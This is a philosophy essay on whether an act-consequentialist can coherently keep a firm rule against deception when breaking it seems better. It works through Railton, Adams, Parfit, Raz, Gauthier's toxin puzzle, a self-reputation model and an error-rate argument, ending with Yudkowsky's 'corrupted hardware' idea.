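Railton said outright that Juan acts wrongly, and knowingly, in visiting his wife instead of writing the cheque. Hare had not gone that far about the father who rescues his son rather than the surgeon. Railton meant only that Juan could have done something better, not that the trip has no merit or that anyone should blame him for it. He openly disagreed with Sidgwick, who had written that a utilitarian must always condemn someone for knowingly doing anything other than what he believes will produce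 the most happiness. Railton suspected that people who feel Juan is right to visit his wife may be reacting to how cold he would have to be to write the cheque instead.

### Whether the act and the character come apart

Robert Adams's *Motive Utilitarianism* (1976) had already described a case like Juan's, in which an art lover called Jack visits the cathedral at Chartres for the first time. Jack had planned to spend the morning there but stays all day, so he will miss his dinner, drive for hours in the dark, which he hates, and struggle to find a bed. Late in the day he is examining the carvings on the choir screen, which he enjoys less than the rest, and he knows he would be happier on balance if he left. But if he had cared enough about maximizing happiness to leave, he would probably have enjoyed the whole cathedral much less. The benefits that justify his enthusiasm come from the frame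 of mind that keeps him there, not from looking at the choir screen.

Adams considered and rejected a defense of Jack. Jack might have been an over-conscientious utilitarian who trained himself to be more spontaneous, which would make his lingering an inescapable part of an earlier right act. If a man jumps from a burning building and breaks his leg, nobody says that he jumped rightly but hit the ground wrongly. Adams replied that a man who has jumped can't avoid the ground, but Jack can leave the choir screen whenever he wants to, so he has a new choice to make. The researcher is in Jack's position. She may have been right to adopt her rule years ago, but she can still overstate the weak result at the hearing, and the earlier decision doesn't settle whether she should.

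Mason (2002), in *Against Blameless Wrongdoing*, denies that consequentialists can separate acts from motives in this way, because she thinks an act, in the sense that matters to them, includes all its motives and side effects. This seems right when a motive's good effects depend on the act. If Linda would lose confidence in Juan's love because he stayed at home, that loss is a reason against staying at home. But Railton has already counted such effects, and the well still does more good. Juan's devotion does most of its good on other days, and he would keep it even if he didn't travel this week.

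In a footnote, Railton allowed for a rare case in which one exception, even one that seemed to be for the best, would completely undermine a good disposition. He said it might not be possible to call the exceptional act right in that case. For example, using the figures above, if a single donation gained 10 units but turned Juan into the cynic who does 400 units less good, he would do better to visit Linda, and the conflict between right act and right character would disappear.

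The loss of a disposition can matter even when it is unlikely. The researcher calculated that overstating her result had an expected net gain of 3 units. Suppose she had left out a 2% chance that she would get used to misleading people and lose an honest character worth 200 units over her career. That risk subtracts 4 units, so overstating has an expected loss of 1 unit. She should check for such effects before concluding that her rule and her calculation conflict. But people commonly tell a lie and remain fairly honest, so the footnote can't remove every conflict. If the chance were 1%, the risk would subtract only 2 units, and overstating would still have an expected gain of 1 unit.

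Philosophers still disagree about whether such conflicts count against consequentialism. In *When a Free Act Costs a Motive*, McDougal defends theories that judge acts and motives directly by their results, both on the assumption that motives determine what people do and on the assumption that they don't.

### How rival theories judge honest testimony

Suppose the researcher gives accurate testimony, although overstating the result really would have been better by 3 units. Railton must say that she acted wrongly. Other consequentialists have tried to avoid this kind of verdict by changing the criterion of rightness.

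The most developed alternative is Hooker's rule-consequentialism. *When Will Your Consequentialist Friend Abandon You for the Greater Good?* (Woodcock 2010) quotes his full criterion. It ranks codes of rules by their expected value if the overwhelming majority of people everywhere, in each new generation, internalized them, meaning that they acquired the corresponding dispositions. Railton instead asks which characters are available to one particular person, given the effects she can have on the world.

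Adams discussed two further theories without fully endorsing either. One of them, motive utilitarianism, says that one pattern of motivation is morally better than another to the extent that it is more useful. It concerns which motives people should have, and Adams insisted that this is a different question from which motives they should try to acquire. He imagined Martha, an over-scrupulous utilitarian who always does the best she can. She even tries to develop absorbing interests of her own, but never manages to. Mary has always had such interests and does more good because of them. The motive utilitarian has some reason to say that Martha has lived less well than Mary, though she has never done anything wrong by act-utilitarian standards.

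Adams proposes conscience utilitarianism as a way to judge acts as well. A person has a duty to do something if and only if the most useful kind of conscience she could have would demand it. Jack has no duty to leave the choir screen, because a conscience that troubled him about such things would spoil too many innocent pleasures. Adams thought the most useful conscience would still object to shoplifting and inconsequential lies, even when they do very little harm. He left open whether it would object to a lie that does the most good.

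| Theory | Her accurate testimony | Her honest character |
|---|---|---|
| Railton's act-consequentialism | Wrong, because overstating would have had better results | May be the best available to her |
| Hooker's rule-consequentialism | Right, if the best code forbids misleading officials and no disaster threatens | Good, if it fits the code that nearly everyone should internalize |
| Adams's motive utilitarianism | No verdict, unless she adds a separate theory of right action | Better the more useful her motives are |
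| Adams's conscience utilitarianism | Her duty, if the most useful conscience would demand it | Best if she has that conscience |

Railton considered and rejected these changes to the criterion. He objected that rule-consequentialism could require people to obey the ideal rules even where others don't accept them and obeying them would therefore be disastrous. He compared this to the old motto about doing justice though the heavens fall: "Let the rules with greatest acceptance utility be followed, though the heavens fall!" Hooker's rule about preventing disasters handles the most extreme cases, but not the researcher's, where honesty makes the outcome only 3 units worse.

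Railton would object to that loss as well, because he thought consequentialism began from the idea that what matters most is whether people actually get the things worth having. He resisted conscience utilitarianism for the same reason. The most useful conscience may sometimes demand an act that isn't the best one available, and he thought such an act would still be wrong.

This keeps Railton's criterion simple, but it means he can tell the researcher who keeps her rule only that she is the right sort of person. Hooker and the conscience utilitarian can tell her that she is doing the right thing.

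### From a marriage to a rule against deceit

Railton wrote that an act-consequentialist can approve of firm commitments to rules as well as to people, including rules that someone keeps even when she knows breaking them would do more good. But he didn't work through an example of such a rule, and a rule against deceit differs from a marriage in ways that affect his argument.

Caring about someone is part of what makes a marriage good. If Juan valued Linda only for the results, they would have a poorer relationship even when he had no difficult choice to make. Honesty seems to depend less on attitude. The committee benefits from the researcher's rule chiefly because she tells it the truth and it can rely on her. If she could be truthful except when a lie really was for the best, it is hard to see what anyone would lose. Railton did count respect as good in itself, so he could say that deceiving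 officials is bad partly because it is disrespectful. But then she should already have counted that disrespect against lying in her calculation.

The argument for a firm rule of honesty therefore depends heavily on whether she could be so selective. She probably couldn't, because her estimates would often be wrong, as Hare and Railton both warned. So the argument for her rule rests more on human error than the argument for Juan's devotion does. The argument for her rule is weaker when she has good grounds to think she hasn't made an error.

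A rule can also be easier to set aside than a marriage. Juan can't decide to love Linda less for one weekend, but the researcher can rewrite one sentence of her testimony. If her rule is only a policy that she reviews before each hearing, Railton's argument gives her no reason not to adopt a slightly more permissive one. The argument applies only if honesty is part of her character, so that she finds it hard to mislead people and would have to become a different sort of person to find it easy. Many people are honest in this way. Like Juan in his marriage, they don't experience themselves as following a policy.

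How much sturdiness a person needs is an empirical question, and the answer may vary from person to person. Woodcock discusses Ralph Nader, the American consumer advocate, who had campaigned for more than fifty years without burning out. Nader's co-workers reported that he had very few close relationships and put his causes ahead of personal loyalty. Woodcock concedes that Nader may be an anomaly, and notes that he came from a caring family, but takes him as a warning to consequentialists who excuse every indulgence as a way of avoiding exhaustion. By the same reasoning, someone who could reliably tell justified lies from unjustified ones would have less need of a firm rule. But it would be harder for her to discover that she had this ability than for Nader to see that he was still working after fifty years, because a person who misleads others may never learn what harm she did.

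### Commitments held on consequentialist terms

Several philosophers have argued that Railton's counterfactual condition undermines the attachments it is supposed to permit. Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, accept that a sophisticated consequentialist may act from affection, without thinking of the general good. They object instead to the dispositions that govern the relationship. Suppose two people visit an elderly neighbour every week and both enjoy her company, but one of them would stop coming if she cut him out of her will. They may feel the same during a visit, but the one who would stop isn't much of a friend. A sophisticated consequentialist isn't after money, but on Cocking and Oakley's account her friendship also depends on something outside it, since she would end it if she could do more good without it.

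Railton had replied to part of this in advance. He argued that if a commitment had to outweigh everything else to be genuine, nobody could be committed to both a spouse and a child, because at most one of those commitments could win when they conflicted. A commitment is genuine because it directly gives someone reasons to act, without reference to some further goal. He also said that commitments differ in what they are contingent on. Juan's depends on his moral character, and people often value a partner's moral character. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that love must be unconditional, but it is less effective against Cocking and Oakley if Juan would leave Linda as soon as he found a slightly better use for his time.

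Elinor Mason replied in 1998, according to Woodcock, that a disposition to end friendships whenever they fall short of the best would itself have bad results, because it would make friends distrustful and leave a person unable to relax with them. A consequentialist should therefore be disposed to commit herself fully. On this reading, the counterfactual condition applies to her disposition to have friends, which she should give up only if having it at all stopped being for the best. Mason's example is Sam, who contracts a disease that makes him violent and a pathological liar.

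Card, in *Consequentialism, teleology, and the new friendship critique*, agrees that consequentialists can be friends but thinks Mason's disposition is too rigid. If someone's friend is drawing him into crime and drug use, and he can't help the friend by staying, he should end that friendship without first having to conclude that he would be better off with no friends at all. Woodcock adds the case of a friend who wants help embezzling money from innocent investors. One defender of Mason replies that these aren't real friendships, but Woodcock points out that people can get the emotional support they need from friends who ask them to do wrong.

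Conee (2001), in *Friendship and consequentialism*, is more optimistic, claiming that consequentialism encourages reasonable people to be extremely good friends. Woodcock thinks they can be, but only if they apply the condition to particular friendships, rather than to each act or to their whole disposition for friendship. They have to reconsider these friendships often enough to avoid indefensible acts of loyalty, but seldom enough to remain capable of loyalty. He admits he has no formula for how often that is.

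Cocking and Oakley's objection has less force when applied to rules than to friendship. A friend wants to matter for her own sake, and may reasonably mind that her place in someone's life depends on the general good. The officials on the committee need the researcher to tell them the truth, whether or not she loves honesty. They have cause for concern only if she might stop doing so at any hearing where she estimated that stopping would have better consequences.

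How firm her rules are depends on where she applies the counterfactual condition. If she applies it to each statement, she will tell the truth only when she thinks the truth is for the best, and her rule is no firmer than a rule of thumb. If she applies it to honesty as a whole, as Mason did with friendship, she faces a version of Card's problem. Suppose she moves to a country where officials use accurate answers to hunt down dissidents. She ought to be able to drop her rule against misleading officials without first deciding to give up honesty altogether.

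The researcher can avoid both results by applying the condition to the rule itself. She would amend the rule if she found that living by it did more harm than good, but she wouldn't reconsider it for a gain of 3 units at one hearing. This fits Railton's wording, since he said that Juan would seek a different sort of life if he thought his own indefensible, and one accurate answer to a committee is not a way of life. She can therefore meet the condition while giving testimony that she believes is not for the best, though she knows that she is still acting wrongly by Railton's criterion.

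## Can one coherently keep a rule when breaking it looks better?

If the policy researcher accepts Railton's criterion, she may think that she ought to overstate her weak test result and still mean to report it accurately. The argument that she should overstate it has three premises:

1. Only results can justify the rule.
2. On all her evidence, breaking the rule now would have better results than keeping it, even counting the effects on her habits and reputation.
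3. A person should do whatever would have the best results on her total evidence.

Suppose someone with a rule against overstating results has counted everything she can think of and still expects overstating one result to gain 3 units of good. It follows that she should break the rule.

To keep her rule, she has to reject a premise or accept the conclusion and explain why she keeps the rule anyway. Some philosophers reject the claim about justification because they think honesty has an authority of its own. Others deny that people should always act on their total evidence. She might also doubt that her evidence favours the lie, since a calculation in favour of lying may itself be a sign of error. That doubt is often reasonable, but if it is correct, she isn't in the hard case that the other replies try to address, where her evidence does favour the lie.

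### Rule worship and the gap

This is the argument behind Smart's charge of rule worship. He concluded that people should treat their moral rules as rules of thumb.

Alexander starts from the same conflict but doesn't think people can resolve it by giving up firm rules. In his view, the best rule to have may lack an exception even for cases in which people should, all things considered, break it, because people may claim the exception wrongly more often than rightly. Without the exception, however, there is a gap between what the rule requires and what people have most reason to do.

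Alexander was writing about law, but he noted that the people we distrust are ourselves in another role. The researcher has good reason to make her rule strict as its author, but she has reason to break it at this hearing as the person who has to follow it. Alexander also accepts that it may be good for people to punish themselves for breaking good rules for good reasons, much as Hare thought a person should feel guilty about a justified lie.

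Alexander argues that someone who can't apply an exception reliably may still be reliable at writing rules, because she may know more, or be deciding in better conditions, when she writes them. The researcher chose her rule at leisure, with her whole career in view and no particular bill at stake. She is in a worse position to estimate consequences on the night before a hearing.

A looser rule doesn't remove the conflict. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer proposed that people treat a rule as a presumption and break it only if the reasons for doing so are stronger by some margin. Suppose the researcher will mislead officials only for a net gain of more than 10 units. Her rule now allows for emergencies, but she faces the same conflict whenever a lie would gain between 0 and 10 units, as it would at this hearing.

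She could reduce the margin to zero, so that she had to be honest unless the reasons against honesty outweighed the reasons for it, including any damage dishonesty would do to the rule itself. Alexander points out that such a rule would be almost worthless, since it only requires her to do whatever she has most reason to do. If he is right, a rule that gives her any real guidance has to be stricter than her reasons for following it.

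Alexander thought that any plausible legal system would contain the gap. Almeida Ribeiro (2018), in *Between Legality and Anarchy*, agrees that the problem is real but argues that it is manageable. Katz and Sandroni (2018), in *Larry Alexander and "the Gap"*, give reasons to think it might be possible to close the gap.

One remedy Alexander considers is making punishment more automatic, which a person can sometimes arrange for herself. The researcher could give her raw results to a colleague who will publish them on the day of the hearing. Exposure would then be almost certain and do 20 units of damage, so a lie that gained 5 units would no longer be worth telling. This is a sensible precaution, but it works by changing the results of lying, and it doesn't help someone who reaches the hearing without having arranged it.

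### Giving the rule authority of its own

If honesty matters apart from its consequences, the researcher has a reason to report the weak result, and her calculation leaves that reason out. Ross thought of promises this way. Michael Moore, another legal philosopher, similarly thought that laws could in their own right give people reasons to act.

Alexander rejects Moore's claim, and he thinks the case of promises is controversial too. If a promise always created a reason to keep it, someone who promised enough people that he would commit a murder could have a duty to commit it. Alexander also notes that the gap would narrow if laws had some weight of their own, but it would close only if that weight were conclusive. Suppose honesty counts for 10 units apart from its results. The researcher should then tell the truth when a lie would gain 3 units, but lie when it would gain 50.

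She would also have stopped being a consequentialist about honesty. Smart thought that people who give rules this kind of authority have to answer a charge of heartlessness, because they seem to care more about following a rule than about preventing avoidable suffering.

She might try to avoid the charge by counting deception among the bad results she wants to prevent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit allows consequentialists to do this, but he points out that it gives everybody the common aim of reducing deception, whereas a rule against deceiving people gives each person the aim of not deceiving anyone herself. If a lobbyist will mislead the committee ten times unless the researcher misleads it once, she serves the common aim by lying. A consequentialist can therefore think deception is bad in itself and still have no firm rule against it.

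### Reasons not to act on one's own assessment

Joseph Raz, in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), questioned whether people should always act on the balance of their reasons. He argued that people sometimes have what he called an exclusionary reason, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a woman hears late in the evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgment, so she decides not to act on her opinion of the investment, whatever that opinion is. She therefore refuses it without having concluded that it is a bad one.

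If the researcher's rule works like this, she doesn't weigh it against the 3 units or treat a bill's better prospects as a reason for misleading officials. She can still believe her calculation, because an exclusionary reason restricts what people act on, not what they think about. This seems true to how conscientious people talk. If someone asked her why she hadn't improved the figure a little, she would probably say that it wasn't hers to improve, and she might not mention the risk of exposure.

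But it is hard to see where a consequentialist would get such a reason. The investor has one because she is tired. If she found that she was alert, she would have no reason to ignore her own opinion. The researcher's judgment may also be unreliable, but she is supposed to have allowed for that in her estimate of 3 units. If she must ignore the estimate even when it is reliable, she needs some further reason, and the obvious one is that the rule has an authority of its own.

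A defender of Raz could reply that people also make mistakes about when they are reliable. If the researcher sets her rule aside whenever she feels sure of her judgment, she will sometimes do so when her judgment is poor. She may do better over her career if she never acts on that feeling. This is a good reason to adopt a rule that excludes certain calculations, and it is close to Hare's reason for holding principles firmly. But it does not close the gap Alexander identified, because when her judgment is sound, she would still do more good by acting on it.

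### Resolute choice and the toxin puzzle

The philosophers Edward McClennen and David Gauthier held that a rational person can carry out a plan because it is her plan, even if she would have chosen differently had she faced the same decision without one. McClennen called such a person resolute. Someone who reconsiders at every step can't count on her own later choices, so she misses benefits that depend on her following through, or has to spend resources on outside arrangements that force her to.

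Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case that seriously challenges this idea. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will be in your account tomorrow morning, hours before you are due to drink. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

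Forming this intention is harder than it seems. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin will only make you ill, so you can see now that you will have no reason to drink it. If you plan to change your mind after midnight, you don't intend to drink it. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist or promising to give away your fortune if you don't drink. Kavka concludes that people can't intend something merely because the intention would be profitable, since intentions depend on reasons for the act itself.

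Gauthier thought a rational person could collect the money. You can't sincerely plan to intend to drink the toxin and then not drink it, so the best available plan is to intend to drink it and then do so. This leaves you with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is much better than having neither. But by the afternoon you already have the money, and drinking the toxin would only make you ill. Kavka mentions that someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from a promise to herself might manage it. She has a reason to drink that other people lack, because she would lose that pride if she didn't.

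A rule of honesty can resemble the toxin case when other people respond to someone's character before she acts. In one of Parfit's examples, your car breaks down in a desert. The only other driver would take you home for a large reward, but you can't pay him until you get there. You are unable to lie convincingly, and you never do anything that you think will be worse for you. He can tell that you wouldn't pay once you were home, since paying would then only cost you money, so he leaves you in the desert. You would have been better off as someone who keeps promises even when keeping them is worse for you. Similarly, the committee may have invited the researcher because it thought she wouldn't exaggerate even in a good cause. By the time she testifies, she already has the benefit of its trust.

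But legislators have no brain scanner, and they may be unable to distinguish a firmly honest witness from one who would lie for 3 units when exposure was unlikely. In that case, the researcher could have planned to lie on such occasions and still have been invited. Resolute choice supports her rule only to the extent that other people can tell whether she is firmly honest.

Parfit objects more generally to inferring that an act is justified because it comes from a good disposition. In his example, you share a desert island with a man who has a bomb and always carries out his threats, even if they will kill him too. He has made you his slave. You free yourself by becoming someone who visibly ignores all threats and believes that ignoring them is always rational. One day he forgets that you have changed, and threatens to blow up the island unless you give him a coconut. You refuse, and he kills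 you both. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the disposition and the belief, but irrational to refuse him the coconut.

Gauthier later came to think that a person should abandon a plan if carrying it out would leave her worse off than if she had never adopted it. By that test, you should hand over the coconut, because your life as a slave was still worth living, but you should drink the toxin, because you will still be much better off than if the billionaire had never called.

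An impartial version of Gauthier's test would give the researcher a firm rule with a limit. Suppose her rule lets her do 200 units of good over her career because people trust her. If she keeps it when a lie would do 3 more units of good, the world is still much better off than if she had never had it. If keeping it would mean 1,000 fewer units of good, she should abandon it.

An act-consequentialist can't use this reasoning as it stands, because she judges an act by what will follow from it. A lie today wouldn't undo the good that the researcher's rule has already done. Even if Gauthier was right about rational plans, he would have shown only that an act-consequentialist can rationally do something she considers wrong.

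### Accepting that the act is wrong

Parfit accepts the argument's conclusion about the act, but he denies that a person must therefore change the disposition that leads her to act wrongly. His first example, about self-interest, is Kate, a writer who wants above all to make her books as good as possible. She often works until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed. She thinks that her life goes well only to the extent that she is happy, and that she would be happier if she worked less hard. But she would work less hard only if she cared much less about her books, and then her work would bore her. Parfit calls this a case of rational irrationality, because Kate believes that overworking is irrational but that getting rid of the desire behind it would be irrational too.

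Parfit's most extreme example draws on the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot your children one by one unless you open your safe. The police are fifteen minutes away, and he will probably kill all of you whether or not you open the safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily insane, and you cheerfully urge him to go ahead. Threats don't work on someone in that state, so he has nothing to gain by staying. It was rational to take the drug, though what you did under its influence was irrational.

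Parfit calls the corresponding situation in morality blameless wrongdoing. Clare gives her child a benefit when she could have given a stranger a much greater one. As a consequentialist, she believes she acted wrongly. But she also believes it would be wrong to make herself love her child less, because people with such love do more good overall. She therefore thinks she deserves no blame. She feels no remorse and doesn't intend to act differently next time.

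Clare's choice is much like that of Railton's Juan, who visits his wife instead of paying for a well. Parfit also applies the same reasoning to a prohibition, imagining that Clare refuses to kill someone even though she believes, correctly, that killing him would make the outcome better. People who want somebody dead can easily persuade themselves that the death would be for the best. Clare therefore has good reason to keep a strong aversion to killing, which should give way only when she believes that a killing would make the outcome very much better. Parfit says that similar but weaker claims apply to deception.

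The researcher can therefore say, in Parfit's terms, that overstating the result would have been right. She didn't do it because she has a strong aversion to deceiving people, and it would be wrong to weaken that aversion.

Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even if it comes from a disposition that one ought to have. If so, she can't show that her testimony was right by pointing to the disposition behind it. Parfit imagines an enemy who will kill your children unless you let him film you in an obscene act. You ought to agree, even though you know that he will use the film to blackmail you and that you will help him commit minor crimes to save your career. He will also kill the children if you escape the blackmail by giving up your career, so you ought to acquire and keep a disposition to help him. But if you refused to help with a particular crime, he would only ruin your career. Saving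 a career doesn't justify committing crimes, so you act wrongly each time you help.

Parfit's account is consistent, and it explains why the researcher might look back on her honest testimony without remorse. It is less helpful while she is preparing the testimony. Clare defends herself by pointing out that she would have acted differently only if her motives had been different. That may be a good defence of a past act, but the researcher can't decide what to write by predicting what she will write.

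Parfit also admits that people may sometimes be able to act against their strongest desires by an effort of will. If so, Clare is morally bad, but only in a very weak sense, because acting rightly would have been so hard for her. The researcher's excuse therefore depends on how strong her aversion to lying is. If she could change the sentence without much effort, she can't say that acting rightly was too hard.

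### When one lapse becomes a precedent

So far the researcher has treated the hearing as a single case. People on diets or budgets often don't see their choices that way. One dessert makes hardly any difference to a dieter's health, but if she eats it she may decide she is hopeless at dieting and stop trying. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, developed an economic model of why this happens.

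In the model, a person doesn't know how strong her will is. She learns something about it when she faces a temptation, but later she can't accurately remember how the temptation felt. She remembers her actions better, so she judges her willpower by them. If she remembers giving in, she expects to give in again.

The model covers two periods, such as the two days of a weekend. On each day, the person can indulge at once, which is worth *a*, or try to resist. If she tries, she later chooses between persevering and giving up. Persevering brings an immediate loss of *c* and a later benefit of *B*, while giving up partway brings a smaller later benefit of *b*. Temptation makes the loss from persevering feel like *c*/β, where β is the strength of her will and is at most 1. On the second day, a weak-willed person gives up, because *c*/β is greater than *B* − *b*.

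On the first day she has more to lose. If she gives up and remembers it, she won't even try on the second day, so she will get *a* instead of *b*. Let λ be the probability that she remembers a lapse, and δ the weight that she gives to the second day. A weak-willed person can resist on the first day only if

*c*/β − (*B* − *b*) ≤ δλ(*b* − *a*).

The left side is how much worse persevering seems than giving up when she considers only the first day. The right side is the most she can expect to lose by damaging her confidence in herself.

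Some invented figures may make this clearer. Suppose that persevering costs 4 units but feels like 8, and that its later benefit is 5 units greater than the benefit of giving up. Considering that day alone, she would give up, because persevering seems 3 units worse. But suppose that if she remembered the lapse, she wouldn't try the next day and would lose 4 units. If she is certain to remember it and cares equally about both days, she should persevere. If she has only a 50% chance of remembering it, her expected loss is 2 units, and she gives up. (This may be why keeping a written record helps people to control themselves.)

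Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment that gives the idea some support. Participants preferred a smaller sum of money immediately to a larger sum in six days, though they preferred the larger sum when both were further off. The experimenters then told them they would face the same choice five times in all and could choose differently each time. A third of them switched to the larger sum. They seem to have treated their first choice as a prediction of the later ones, although Bénabou and Tirole acknowledge that no study had directly tested whether self-reputation explains such behaviour.

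The model also implies that a lapse has little effect as a precedent if the person will probably forget it, if little depends on whether she tries again, or if she won't face a similar temptation. A good excuse can also protect her from this effect. A runner who stays home during a dangerous storm hasn't learned that she is lazy, as long as she can later distinguish a real storm from drizzle that she exaggerated.

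Bénabou and Tirole find that a flexible rule with exceptions for hard cases no longer works if a person can't verify her excuses later. She then loses some of her self-control or becomes too strict with herself. They suggest that misers, workaholics and people with anorexia may be so afraid of seeming weak to themselves that they persevere even when it harms them.

The researcher has many hearings ahead of her, and she would probably remember having misled a committee. Her excuse would be that the bill was important and her calculation sound. Years later, she would find that excuse hard to verify and easy to use again. She may well have underestimated how much more likely this would make her to mislead another committee. The effect would be much smaller at her last hearing before retirement.

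Unlike the researcher, however, the dieter regards giving in as a mistake, and she has reason to fear making it again. If the researcher's lie really is for the best, she has learned that she lies when lying is for the best, which needn't worry a consequentialist. She should worry only if the lie also makes her more likely to deceive people when it isn't for the best. And even a large effect of this kind is one of the results of lying. It may show that her calculation was wrong, but if she has already counted it and the lie still has better results than honesty, it gives her no reason to keep the rule.

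### Three kinds of coherence

Someone who asks whether the researcher's position is coherent may be asking whether her beliefs contradict one another, whether anyone could live for long with such a combination of beliefs and feelings, or whether she acts rationally when she gives her testimony.

| Reply | Are her beliefs consistent? | Is her psychology stable? | Does she act rationally at the hearing? |
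|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty has authority of its own | Yes, if she gives up act-consequentialism | Yes | Yes, unless the gain outweighs honesty |
| Exclusionary reasons | Yes | Probably, if she doesn't keep reopening the question | Only if she has reason to ignore even a reliable calculation |
| Resolute choice | Yes, if a rational act can be wrong | Yes, if she cares about following through | Yes, if Gauthier is right about the toxin |
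| Parfit's blameless wrongdoing | Yes | Only if her aversion to lying survives her knowing its purpose | Not if she thinks she has most reason to do what is right |
| Lapses as precedents | Yes | Yes, while she fears losing confidence in herself | Yes, but only if this effect makes honesty the better act |

Consistency is the easiest of these to achieve. The researcher believes that overstating the result would be right and that making herself less honest would be wrong. She also knows she will report the result accurately. She would contradict herself only if she also believed that reporting it accurately was the right act.

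Stability is harder, because she has to keep her rule while remembering that she adopted it for its results. Williams thought that nobody could hold both views of a situation at once. Parfit considered a drastic solution: consequentialists could make themselves believe that acts such as stealing are intrinsically wrong. They might have to use hypnosis and then forget why. But if circumstances changed and their new beliefs made a disaster such as nuclear war more likely, nobody would remember the reason for revising them. Parfit therefore thought that at least a few people should continue to believe in consequentialism.

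The researcher probably doesn't need to deceive herself. Railton observed that people don't constantly reassess the commitments that shape their lives, even though those commitments are conditional. If she regards honesty as settled and would think less of herself after a lie, she may keep her rule for decades without much strain.

Her position is hardest to defend at the hearing itself. If she accepts all three premises, she believes she should overstate the result but doesn't. Philosophers call acting against one's better judgment *akrasia*, or weakness of will, and usually consider it irrational even when the motive is admirable. Raz could defend her if she had a reason to ignore a calculation she knew was reliable, and Gauthier could if past benefits gave her a reason to carry out her plan. But neither reason comes from the consequences of the testimony she is about to give.

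An act-consequentialist who accepts the premises can therefore keep a firm rule without contradicting herself, and probably without much psychological strain. But she doesn't act rationally in following it unless she doubts that her evidence favours the lie. She may have good grounds for doubt even after checking her figures, because people who conclude that they should deceive someone for the greater good are so often mistaken.

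## What a firm rule gains: fewer errors and more trust

The policy researcher's rule against misleading officials may save her from mistakes and give officials a reason to trust her. An act-consequentialist can count both as good results of having the rule. Both benefits have limits, which matter most when the stakes are very high.

### Why a calculation can count against itself

Suppose that over a long career the researcher is tempted 1,000 times to mislead someone for a good cause, and that misleading them really would have better results in 20 of these cases. She is good at telling the cases apart. She recognises 90% of the cases where misleading someone would help, and mistakes only 10% of the other 980 for such cases. She will therefore conclude that she should break her rule 116 times, rightly in 18 cases and wrongly in 98, which makes her right about 16% of the time.

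Justified exceptions to a good rule are rare, so most apparent exceptions are mistakes. Doctors have the same problem when they test people without symptoms for a rare disease. Even if the test is accurate, most of those who test positive don't have the disease.

Whether she should keep the rule also depends on how much good or harm each exception does. Let *p* be the share of tempting cases in which breaking the rule truly helps, *s* the chance that her calculation detects this, and *f* the chance that it favours breaking the rule when she shouldn't. Let *G* be the gain from a justified exception and *L* the loss from an unjustified one. Breaking the rule whenever her calculation favours it does better than always keeping it only if

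*p* · *s* · *G* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *L*.

The left side is the average gain per tempting case from her justified exceptions, and the right side is the average loss from her mistakes. If a justified exception gains 100 units of good and an unjustified one loses 20, the left side is 0.02 × 0.9 × 100, or 1.8, and the right side is 0.98 × 0.1 × 20, or 1.96. The loss is slightly larger than the gain, so she should keep the rule. If *f* were 9% instead of 10%, the right side would fall to 1.76 and she would do better to follow her calculations.

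As in Hare's seat belt example, the size of the gains and losses matters as well as their frequency, a point Railton also makes. A policy that is usually wrong can still be the better one if its few successes are large enough.

The researcher can use this reasoning against the premise that her evidence favours the lie. Her evidence includes both her calculation and the poor record of such calculations. If her case is typical of the 116, she has a 16% chance of gaining 100 units and an 84% chance of losing 20, for an expected loss of about 1.4 units. Once she takes this into account, the rule no longer conflicts with her best estimate. To still favour the lie, she needs a specific reason to think her case is better than the typical one, and feeling sure of her figures isn't such a reason.

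### What happens when the stakes rise

The result changes if justified exceptions gain 1,000 units instead of 100. The left side becomes 18 and the right side is still 1.96, so she should break the rule whenever her calculation favours doing so, even though she will usually be wrong. But if the loss from a mistake also grows tenfold, to 200 units, the right side becomes 19.6 and she should keep the rule. The argument from error therefore supports a rule at extreme stakes only if the possible losses also grow or her calculations become less reliable.

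When someone breaks a rule to serve a cause, the potential loss often grows with the importance of the cause, because breaking the rule puts that same cause at risk. If the danger of human extinction makes the researcher's bill ten times as valuable, it also makes it ten times as important that legislators believe the next witness who warns them about that danger. By contrast, if Ana stops to help at an accident on her way to the café, the severity of the injuries doesn't make her friend's wasted evening any worse. The same inequality that justifies Ana in stopping may require the researcher to report her result accurately.

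However, the researcher can't assume that the losses from lying will always grow with the gains. If this were the last bill that could make any difference, she would have no later testimony to damage, so she would have much to gain by lying and little to lose. People who believe that time is running out should be wary of this reasoning. The belief removes most of the apparent downside of breaking rules, and they may have reached it by the same fallible methods as the rest of their calculation.

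A higher rate of false alarms isn't enough by itself to justify the rule. If the gain were 1,000 and the loss 20, keeping the rule would be better only if *f* exceeded 92%. If the gain were 10,000, keeping it would be worse even if *f* were 100%.

A fall in *p* could do more. If exceptions worth 1,000 units are ten times rarer than exceptions worth 100, *p* is 0.002, the two sides are 1.8 and about 2, and she should keep the rule. Such a fall is plausible when the gain exists only in someone's estimate. Multiplying a guessed probability by a guessed value can produce an enormous expected gain, and the larger the result, the more likely that one of the guesses is badly wrong. The fall isn't plausible when the stakes are in plain view, as when Ana can see the crashed car and knows without a model that someone needs help.

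So the argument from error still has force when the stakes are high, but how much depends on the case. It is strongest where a mistake would damage what the person is trying to protect, and where the person can only guess at the size of the gain.

### Corrupted hardware

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that some of the errors treated above as accidents have a systematic cause. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggests that humans evolved to start revolutions in the sincere belief that they were morally better than the corrupt people in charge, and then to become corrupt themselves once they had power. Ancestors who behaved this way left more descendants. If so, a person's belief that it would be right to seize power is weak evidence that seizing it would do any good.

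Yudkowsky compares this to running a program on corrupted hardware. People can't simply correct for the fault, because their distorted judgments look to them like plain facts. He proposes identifying the kinds of act that people misjudge and prohibiting them outright, as in "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He thinks it may be wiser not to say "even when it seems good for the tribe", because people will then answer that in their case it really is good for the tribe.

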